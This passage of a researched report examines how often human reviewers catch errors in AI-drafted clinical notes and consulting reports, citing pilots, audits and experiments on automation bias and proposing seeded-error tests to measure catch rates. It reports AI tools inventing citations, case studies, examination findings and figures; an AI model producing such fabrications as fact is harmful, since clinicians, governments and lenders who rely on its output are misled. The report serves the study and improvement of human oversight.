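A clinic comparing two products should run both on the same consultations and have the same reviewers apply one written definition of an error. It should count the notes with at least one error and, if possible, include some notes written by clinicians for comparison. In one vendor's evaluation, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes but also in 20% of the physicians' own. The test also has to be large enough to tell the products apart. The strict panel's result for 115 notes had a confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, so a trial of that size will not distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage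 points.

### Physicians' assessments of their own notes

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes on real visits in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% of these drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had misreported something from the conversation, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. The physicians rated most of the errors mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

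Taylor's physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, so about 32% had at least one problem. That is close to the census figure of 31.3%, probably by coincidence. The physicians had been in the room and could recognise a false examination finding without a transcript, but they relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and could not report an omission they had forgotten. Taylor's 18% is therefore best read as the share of drafts with an omission that the physician still remembered.

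The vendor also measured how much physicians edited the pilot's notes, and their individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. Among 960 notes with their own figures, the median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The amount of editing doesn't show how carefully a physician reviewed a note. A physician may rewrite half a note because they dislike the scribe's style and still miss a wrong dose, or may read every line and change only one number. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, against 8.3% in family practice, and the difference may reflect what each specialty wants in a note. Taylor suggests watching for changes over time. If a physician who used to edit most notes begins to approve them untouched, either the scribe has improved or the physician has stopped reading, and someone should compare a few of the notes with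 the recordings.

### Ontario's test and its missing sign-off

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the errors that every approved scribe made in the province's procurement test. Medical professionals compared the notes with the two simulated recordings. Notes from 12 vendors named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Some notes contained invented details, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests and the finding "no masses found". The omissions concerned the patient's mental health problems, and six vendors' notes left out key details of these in both recordings.

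The test counted vendors rather than notes, so its results can't be compared with the share of faulty notes in the census or in Taylor's pilot. The results may also make the products look better than they are, because vendors produced their notes offline and unobserved. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy. A vendor needed 371 of 530 points overall to qualify, so it could have qualified with no points for accuracy.

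Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, responded to the errors by saying that practitioners would always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). OntarioMD, which had helped plan the procurement, issued guidelines on reviewing the notes. But the auditor found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so, and recommended requiring it. The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies manageable with disciplined procurement and human review. But Ontario's procurement put little weight on accuracy, and without sign-offs the province has no routine record of whether the reviews take place.

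The auditor cited Britain as a stricter example because the NHS told its organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. The British position has since loosened. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* explains that, under new guidance, some products that only transcribe and summarise conversations for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. For these products, Britain now relies on the signing clinician much as Ontario does.

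## Checking financial and accounting work

A reviewer checking an earnings summary or a cost estimate usually has better evidence than a clinician checking a note. Most of the figures come from a ledger, a company filing or a dataset that still exists, and anyone with a spreadsheet can redo the arithmetic. But a reviewer can't tell that a number is wrong just by looking at it. A model can also copy a number correctly from a filing and still make a false statement if the number is for another year or in another currency.

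### Seven steps

1. Trace every figure to the ledger, filing or dataset it came from, and write the page or cell beside it. Use the original, since a press release or an earlier summary may repeat somebody else's mistake. Send any figure without a source back to the drafter.
2. Confirm the period, the currency and the unit. Check whether the figure covers a quarter or a year, and whether the table is in thousands or millions.
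3. Recompute every total, percentage and ratio from the traced figures. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, a blog post by a vice president at the insurer MetLife, adds date calculations with several steps to this list. Use a spreadsheet, because a model's recalculation is one more output to check.
4. Compare each figure wherever it appears, including the headline, the charts and the covering email.
5. Open every cited source and read the relevant passage.
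6. Confirm each claim about a named organisation with that organisation or in its own publications.
7. Have a second person approve the final version. This person should repeat some of the checks without seeing the first reviewer's results, and should approve exactly the file that goes out.

Tracing the inputs to their sources comes before recomputing, because a ratio recalculated from wrong inputs will seem to confirm a wrong answer. Hom also asks the model what it assumed and what it is unsure about. The replies may point to weak spots, but they come from the same model, so a reassuring reply doesn't justify skipping a step.

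### An invented earnings summary

Larkmoor Foods and the research firm in this example are fictional. Suppose Larkmoor's annual report contains the following figures, in millions of pounds, for years ending 30 June. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

| | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 420.0 | 400.0 |
| Operating profit | 37.8 | 36.0 |
| EBITDA | 56.0 | 54.0 |
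| Net debt | 84.0 | 81.0 |

A language model summarises the report for a bank's credit team.

> **This example is invented and should not be cited.** Larkmoor Foods raised revenue by 5% to £420.0 million in the year to 30 June 2026. Operating profit was £36.0 million. Net debt of £84.0 million was 1.2 times EBITDA of £56.0 million. Larkmoor has 18% of the British chilled soup market, according to Pellwick Research's *Chilled Soup Outlook 2026*.

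The reviewer finds revenue of £420.0 million in the 2026 column and divides it by the £400.0 million for 2025. The growth is 5%, so the first sentence is correct.

Searching the annual report for "36.0" also produces a match, and a hurried reviewer might stop there. Step 2 catches the error, because £36.0 million is the operating profit for 2025 and the 2026 figure is £37.8 million. Anyone who remembered last year's result would conclude from the summary that profit had not changed, when it had risen 5%.

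The net debt and EBITDA figures in the third sentence are correct and from the right year, so they pass steps 1 and 2. The ratio fails step 3, because 84.0 ÷ 56.0 is 1.5, not 1.2. If Larkmoor's loan agreement limits its net debt to 1.4 times EBITDA, the summary wrongly shows the company within that limit.

The reviewer catches the fabricated market report in step 5, after finding neither its title nor the firm. The reviewer then has to find a real source for the 18% market share or remove the sentence, because deleting only the reference would leave the figure without a source.

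None of these steps finds an omission. Suppose a note in the annual report says that Larkmoor's largest customer will leave in December, but the summary leaves out this fact, which the credit team needs. As with a clinical note, the reviewer should list the important facts before opening the draft. For a lender, these include lost customers, restated accounts and doubts about the company's survival.

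### Wrong numbers in published reports

Several consulting reports contain similar mistakes. Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities in Perth. The Guardian found two wrong totals in the study, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. In one scenario for merging two of the universities, the study listed costs of A$514 million up to "day 1" and A$145 million over the next five years, but gave the total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. In a scenario for merging all three, it listed A$396 million and A$116 million, but gave the total as A$823 million instead of A$512 million.

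A reviewer can do these additions in seconds. They show only that the three numbers cannot all be right, so the reviewer still has to trace the parts to find the wrong one. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state government said it had been told the errors did not change the modelling or the findings. Perhaps the study's model added up correctly and the mistakes arose when someone wrote the appendix. Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise and proofread, but neither account says that AI produced the wrong sums.

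GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes a 2025 EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes that used the figure US$200 billion for two different things. The executive summary gave it as the value of the world market in loyalty points and said that 30% to 50% of points go unused. Page 10 gave it as the value of the unused points alone. If at most half of all points go unused, the whole market would have to be worth at least US$400 billion. A reviewer who checked only one of these pages could miss the conflict, which step 4 exposes. The report also said on one page that attacks had risen 89% since 2019, and on another that they had risen 89% between 2018 and 2019. Its source partly confirmed the second version. Step 2 is meant to catch such errors.

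A reviewer can easily trace figures that come from a published dataset. An Accenture report on AI in Africa placed Ghana 47th and Uganda 74th in Oxford Insights' index of how ready governments are for AI. The index itself ranks them 141st and 132nd, according to Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, a Swedish article from November 2026. Accenture says that people, not AI, caused the errors in its report, according to TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*. In either case, a reviewer could find the wrong ranks by checking them against the index.

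A figure can differ from its apparent source without being wrong. A KPMG report of October 2025 on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, cited "KPMG research" for the claim that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, put the figure at 71%, up from 64% the year before. GPTZero thinks the 55% was probably meant to come from this survey, but allows that there may be a plausible explanation for the difference. The reviewer should ask the drafter where the 55% came from before changing anything.

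### Invented sources and case studies

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page Deloitte report on the computer systems that automate welfare penalties. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor at the same university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, according to Newsday. They included references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a generative AI system, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The department said the recommendations had not changed.

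News coverage of the fee shows why step 2 includes the currency. Paoli gives the fee as $290,000, while Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* gives it as $440,000. The first figure is in US dollars and the second is in Australian dollars, but neither article specifies the currency.

Rudge caught the made-up book because he knew the work of its supposed author. Most reviewers won't have that knowledge, but they can find the same kind of error by looking up every source.

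Invented papers may do more harm when a calculation depends on them. A Deloitte report for a Canadian province's health department used nonexistent papers to support cost-effectiveness analyses, according to Fortune (2025). Deloitte Canada said it was making a small number of citation corrections and stood by its recommendations. A reviewer who finds such a paper should rerun the calculation without anything taken from that paper and check whether the conclusion still holds.

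GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 sources in EY Canada's loyalty report were fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken web pages, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. Some of the sources with broken links may be real, because publishers often move or delete pages. One of the clearer cases is a citation to a McKinsey report that does not exist. GPTZero traced it to a blog post on a financial technology site, which had cited the same report six months earlier. A reviewer who searched the web for the title would have found a match, and would have had to look for the report itself, on McKinsey's site for example, to discover the error. EY removed its report in May 2026.

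The KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the 45 citations in the KPMG report. Investigators judged five accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had a false title, author or other detail, and the other 12 were too vague to trace. The investigators also judged whether each of the 33 sources they could identify supported the claim it was cited for. The table combines both sets of judgments.

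| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Real source, false details | 11 | 5 | 12 | 28 |

A program that checked only whether the citations were accurate would have approved five, of which only one fully supported its claim, and rejected 28 for false details, including 11 that fully supported theirs. One of the two accurate citations that failed seems to have been attached to the wrong paragraph. A reviewer who read the sources would have found that claims about AI agents at KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, rested on an article in which the "agents" were people.

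Some of the organisations in the case studies also rejected KPMG's descriptions of them in replies to the Financial Times, which Business Today reports in *KPMG pulls AI report after companies flag ‘made up’ case studies*. The bank UBS called a claim that it used AI agents in investment advice and risk management "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways said its description was "not accurate", and Transport for London called its own "misleading". KPMG could have got these answers before publication by sending each organisation the paragraph about it. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, about eight months after publishing it (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

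GPTZero sells AI detection and a citation-checking tool, and its investigations advertise both. The tool flags any citation it cannot verify online, so it produces more false alarms than missed errors. GPTZero says its staff verified the results by hand, and the Financial Times separately verified errors in the KPMG report. Rudge's discovery did not depend on GPTZero. The cause of the errors is less certain, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), nobody has confirmed how far AI was involved in the KPMG report.

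Some drafts contain a direct trace of a chatbot. A link to a World Health Organization report in Deloitte's university study included ChatGPT metadata, and Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, mentions a link ending in "chatgpt.com" in reports from PwC's Middle East firm. Somebody probably copied such a link from a chatbot, though this does not prove that the source is false. A reviewer can search a draft for "chatgpt" in a few seconds and open those sources first.

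### Reviews designed for human error

All these firms employ people to check numbers. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, offers an explanation for their failures in the magazine of ACCA, an international association of accountants. The article presents his own argument, not ACCA guidance.

Ghani argues that traditional reviews are designed to catch human mistakes, such as poor judgment, data taken from the wrong place and faulty calculations, rather than invented sources. He adds that automation bias leads reviewers to trust whatever a system produces. He thinks the firms almost certainly reviewed these reports before publishing them, so he concludes that the reviews were too vague to detect hallucinations and that firms must redesign them.

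A manager reading an analyst's cost estimate would normally question the assumptions before wondering whether the cited papers exist, because analysts rarely invent papers. The same habit of assuming that cited sources exist let invented cases into legal briefs.

The published failures don't establish that the reviews took place. KPMG said it expects its people to validate content and verify independent sources, and that employees may have breached its AI policies. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations, claims or sources. If GPTZero is right, people skipped the review, and a better-designed one would have helped only if it was also harder to skip.

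Ghani's own remedies also weaken his case. He lists six minimum checks for AI-assisted reports, but the two he says could have prevented the published errors are old ones. One is manually verifying inputs and sources. The other is analytical review, in which an accountant checks whether figures are plausible and consistent with each other. Ghani says this would have exposed EY's US$200 billion error. The other four are standard prompts, approved tools, labels on AI-generated text, and performance measures with confidence levels. These may improve drafts or help a reviewer decide where to look, but none tests a particular figure.

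A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend, which is that the old checks can find machine errors but firms have to apply them to items they used to take on trust, including every reference and total. Ghani has no test data to show that reviewers miss more machine errors than human ones. He also says that hallucinations cost businesses US$67 billion in 2024, but he attributes the figure to unnamed "multiple studies", so it is too poorly sourced for a business case. An experiment could test the main claim by giving reviewers drafts with equal numbers of human and machine errors, without telling them which drafts are which.

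Ghani's advice on reconciliations is useful whatever the experiment would find. In a bank reconciliation, software matches each line of the bank statement to a ledger entry and sets aside the lines it cannot match. People naturally spend their time on those lines, but Ghani wants them to check the confident matches too. Suppose two customers each owe £4,800 and one pays. If the software credits the wrong customer, the totals still agree, and the firm sends a reminder to the customer who has paid. Tracing a random sample of confident matches to the names on the bank statement gives the firm a chance to find such errors.

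### What is missing for audits, trades and personal advice

The published failures described here were all in consulting or marketing documents, not audits, trades or advice to individual investors. Deloitte wrote its reports for governments. EY consultants used the loyalty report to promote cybersecurity services, according to International Accounting Bulletin. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* notes that EY said the report was not connected to work for any client. Errors in a marketing report are not evidence that the same firm's audits contain them, because different people do audits under different rules.

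Like the count of court decisions, these cases do not yield an error rate. GPTZero faulted 15 of the 89 sources in the Accenture report, for example, but it chose which reports to examine by searching for suspect citations. Dagens PS lists failures at five firms, all discovered by outsiders, and notes that its list omits errors that firms catch in time.

These cases don't provide the figures a bank, broker or audit firm would need: the error rate of its own AI-drafted summaries, reconciliations and client letters; how many of the faulty drafts its reviewers correct; and how long a proper check takes.

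In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, warned that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits, according to Paoli. The warning suggests that the firms could not tell at the time whether the tools made their audits better or worse, but it does not mean that the audits were bad. FINRA's supervision rules determine who must approve many communications at American brokers, but they do not show how carefully supervisors read what they approve.

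Anyone judging a financial firm's review should therefore ask for its own figures. A firm without any can start with a quarter whose accounts it has already closed and checked. It can have the model redraft the summaries from the original ledgers and filings, apply the seven steps to every draft, and record which step found each error. If most of the errors are numbers from the wrong period, for example, the firm can change the template to require a date for every number.

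## How many errors reviewers catch, and how to measure it

The best figures on catch rates (the share of flawed drafts that reviewers correct) come from medicine. Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary batch of drafts contains, so researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers correct.

### Four flawed replies among eighteen

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from one hospital system 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors, which are listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed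 to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four flawed drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

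Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four of the 20 physicians must have edited each flawed draft but left the error in. As in Taylor's pilot, the amount of editing is a poor measure of review.

Asking reviewers for their own assessment doesn't help much either. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, also found that participants were often highly confident after missing a hidden defect, and that seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct their confidence.

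The simulation is a poor guide to the catch rate in a real clinic. No patient could come to harm, which may have made the physicians less careful, and they didn't know the people they were writing to. With only four errors, a different selection could have produced a quite different average. The catch rate for each error is also imprecise. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. Every physician started from an AI draft, so there is no way to tell how many would have overlooked the child's ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves.

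### Wrong advice from a machine, or from anyone

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, described in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

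The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

These scores measure physicians' diagnostic reasoning, not the share of errors they caught. Under the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), graders would award points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. A physician could therefore accept a wrong suggestion and still earn points. The 73.3% also includes the three cases in which the advice was sound. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group did overall, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some may never have seen an error.

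Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the conclusion that automation bias caused the drop. They argue that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A colleague's mistaken opinion or a bad referral letter might mislead a doctor just as easily. Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT and differed only in whether some of it was wrong, so comparing them cannot show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

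To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group that received the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. If physicians resisted the colleague's errors more often than ChatGPT's, automation bias would explain the difference. If they did equally badly with both, wrong information would be enough to explain the result. Another group, given no advice, would show how many cases these physicians get wrong unaided.

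Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already made the main comparison in *Do as AI say*, using chest X-rays. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight cases each, with a suggested diagnosis for every case. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, and two of the eight that each participant saw were wrong. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

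Wrong advice made the diagnoses much less accurate. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases in which the advice was wrong. The radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of the diagnoses. People who say they distrust AI may therefore still be influenced by its answers.

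This result supports the critics, but it isn't conclusive for text written by a language model, because the advice concerned X-rays and the study had no group without advice. In a follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, so the label can affect accuracy.

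The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If people are less critical of machines than of other people, teaching them to distrust AI should help, and in a later trial warnings shown beside the advice did raise physicians' scores. If any wrong draft misleads its reader, a partner reviewing an associate's own work has the same problem as someone reviewing AI text, and both need to consult the source record before the draft shapes their view.

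Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which only some specialists had a chatbot's help with incoming patients. A classifier could hardly distinguish their clinical notes from those of the other specialists, which the researchers took as compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the model's text. But the researchers did not count how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians corrected. Where the chatbot was right, the notes could look alike whether or not the physicians had checked its work.

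### From 63.6% to 7.8% in dictated notes

O'Kane and colleagues cite a much better result for human review. They write that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers took 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations, and compared three versions of each note with a careful new transcript of the recording.

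| Version of the note | Notes with at least one clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by the speech recogniser | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After editing by a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After review and signature by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages count notes with at least one such error, not the share of errors that remained. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note. Two different people had reviewed each note, and the transcriptionists did most of the work. They reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then removed about half of what was left. (These are net figures, since a reviewer can also introduce an error.)

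A clinic that adopts an ambient scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the physicians' figure of one half is more relevant. It may understate what physicians can do, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors. But those physicians were also reviewing nearly clean drafts, while a scribe's draft reaches the physician with all its errors.

Some physicians apparently signed notes without reading them. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these blanks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant.

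Dictation errors are probably easier to spot than a language model's errors. The physician chose the words and may remember them, and the transcriptionist works from the recording. Many dictation errors are also nonsense, so even a reader who has never heard the recording can tell that something is wrong. The recogniser turned "serial high resolution anoscopy" into "cereal high resolution anoscopy", and had a patient driving an Academy instead of a Camry. A language model that invents an examination finding will usually write it in a normal clinical sentence.

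The difference is one of degree, because some dictation errors leave a sentence that reads normally. In one note, speech recognition software inserted "no" before "distal biliary obstruction", which reversed the finding. In another, the words "as needed" were missing from an instruction to give oxycodone every four hours as needed. Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician noticed, so the signed note had the patient taking an opioid around the clock. Errors in clinical information made up 15.8% of all errors in the first drafts but 26.9% after the transcriptionists had finished, so the transcriptionists removed a larger share of the slips in ordinary English than of the errors in medical content.

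### Lawyers and financial staff

We found no comparable test of lawyers or financial staff, although one may exist. Court decisions can't be used to measure how many errors reviewers catch, because they leave out the errors that reviewers corrected.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) provides a dataset that could be used to test legal reviewers. The researchers classified the citation errors in real court filings, then inserted such errors into excerpts from briefs to create 1,300 test excerpts. They tested five language models but no lawyers. GPT-5, working in several steps with tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about 41% of its flags were correct. All the models had difficulty detecting the subtler kinds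 of error.

A law firm could test its own associates on a sample of these excerpts, giving them access to a legal database and a realistic time limit. Until then, the evidence on lawyers is mostly their own impressions. For example, American public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misrepresentations harder to spot than obvious citation errors, as Charlotin did.

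The nearest evidence in finance is about forecasts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) follows analysts who adopted an AI platform from FactSet, a financial data company, and finds that their forecasts became less accurate. The researchers considered whether the analysts had cut back on human review to publish sooner. They found no evidence of the larger drop in accuracy that this should have caused in reports published promptly. A forecast can be wrong for many reasons besides a false statement in a draft, so neither finding shows how many errors the analysts caught.

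### Why reviewers miss errors

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. The clearest measurement of it in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection also applies to this experiment, because nobody received the same wrong suggestions from a person.

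The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes this bias from complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it is usually right. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* may have become complacent very quickly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but people reviewing a good tool's drafts will often read dozens of correct ones between two errors.

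People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) described this problem in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using examples such as looking for knives in luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

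Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell sharply when people could correct a hasty answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention. If Fleck and Mitroff are right, the effect may be weaker in document review, where people can go back and reread. Being able to reread would help less with lapses of attention, because a lawyer whose mind wandered would not know there was anything to go back for.

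All of these experiments used images, and the effect may not carry over to reading a text such as a judgment. If it does, better models will reduce missed errors by less than their error rates suggest. Suppose a tool makes errors in 20% of 1,000 drafts and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, leaving 40 missed. An improved version makes errors in only 5%, but reviewers now catch only half of the faulty drafts. They miss 25, when they would have missed 10 at the old catch rate. That is still fewer than before, but the organisation would not notice that its reviewers had become less effective unless it measured their catch rate.

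AHRQ says time pressure makes all this worse, and that hospitals often introduce AI because clinicians are already overloaded. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task. That doesn't prove that extra time would have helped the others, since dealing with a defect also takes time.

The fluency of AI-generated text may also make reviewers miss errors, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. One way to test it would be to give reviewers the same false statements in polished and in clumsy prose.

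### Planting errors in the queue

A team can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors, called seeded errors, in the drafts that reviewers receive. Airports in many countries already test their baggage screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the airports' software projects an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener noticed it, and tells them afterwards that the threat was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

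For AI-generated drafts, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Define an error and a catch in writing, because the standard alone can change a count enormously, as it did in Fox and colleagues' census of scribes. A strict definition of a catch is that the text the reviewer approves no longer contains the error.
2. Collect errors that the tool has really made, from testing before deployment or from earlier corrections. Include omissions and misrepresentations as well as inventions.
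3. Take drafts that somebody has checked thoroughly against the source record, and plant one error in each.
4. Tell the reviewers that the programme exists, but not which drafts are part of it.
5. Give the list of seeded drafts to someone outside the review, who removes them before release. In a hospital, use test records, so that a planted error can never enter a patient's chart.
6. Record which errors each reviewer caught, how long the review took, and which correct passages the reviewer wrongly changed.

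Giving all reviewers the same drafts makes them easier to compare. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses this design for research papers. The researchers planted 36 errors in a paper written by an AI agent and gave every participant an identical copy with the accompanying code. Participants had one hour to locate and explain each problem. The researchers also needed written rules for deciding whether a comment matched a planted error, because a vague remark that a section "seems off" could otherwise count as a catch.

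Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 seeded errors. The catch rate is 18 ÷ 20 = 90%, but 20 errors are a small sample. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With p the observed rate, n the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.9 and n = 20 (18 of 20 errors caught), this gives an interval of about 70% to 97%. A team that catches 16 of 20 has an interval of about 58% to 92%, so 20 errors are too few to show which team is better. With 90 of 100 caught, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%. All of these intervals assume that each error is caught or missed independently of the others, so the true uncertainty is larger if, for example, one tired reviewer handled half of the drafts.

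The interval matters when a manager uses the result to estimate missed errors. If reviewers corrected 45 faulty drafts last quarter and the catch rate is 90%, there were about 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 faulty drafts, and reviewers missed five. At 70%, there were about 64 and they missed 19, while at 97% they missed about one.

The result also depends on which errors the team plants. If the 20 seeds were 12 invented cases and eight misrepresented ones, and the reviewers caught all of the invented cases and six of the misrepresented ones, they caught 18, or 90%. With four invented cases and 16 misrepresented ones, the same reviewers would be expected to catch 4 + 12 = 16, or 80%. The team should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error, and plant errors in roughly the proportions the tool produces.

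Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added 50 trials with a known target and feedback. Later experiments suggested that the added trials worked by making targets seem more common. The added trials helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones. A law firm that plants only invented cases may therefore train its reviewers to look for invented cases and learn little about how many other errors they catch.

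A heavily seeded queue will probably overstate the everyday catch rate for the same reason. If 200 weekly drafts normally include ten with errors, adding 20 seeded drafts triples the number of faulty ones. Planting two a week would disturb the work much less, but the team would need 50 weeks to collect 100 results. The team could start with a short period of heavy seeding to find serious weaknesses, treat that result as optimistic, and then continue at the lower rate.

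### Comparing two reviewers' findings

Another method uses the errors already in the drafts. Two reviewers check the same texts without seeing each other's notes, and someone compares the errors they found. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose Anna finds 30 errors, Ben finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Ben found 18 of Anna's 30, so his catch rate seems to be 60%. If his 24 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Written as one formula, the estimate is

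total = Anna's errors × Ben's errors ÷ shared errors = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

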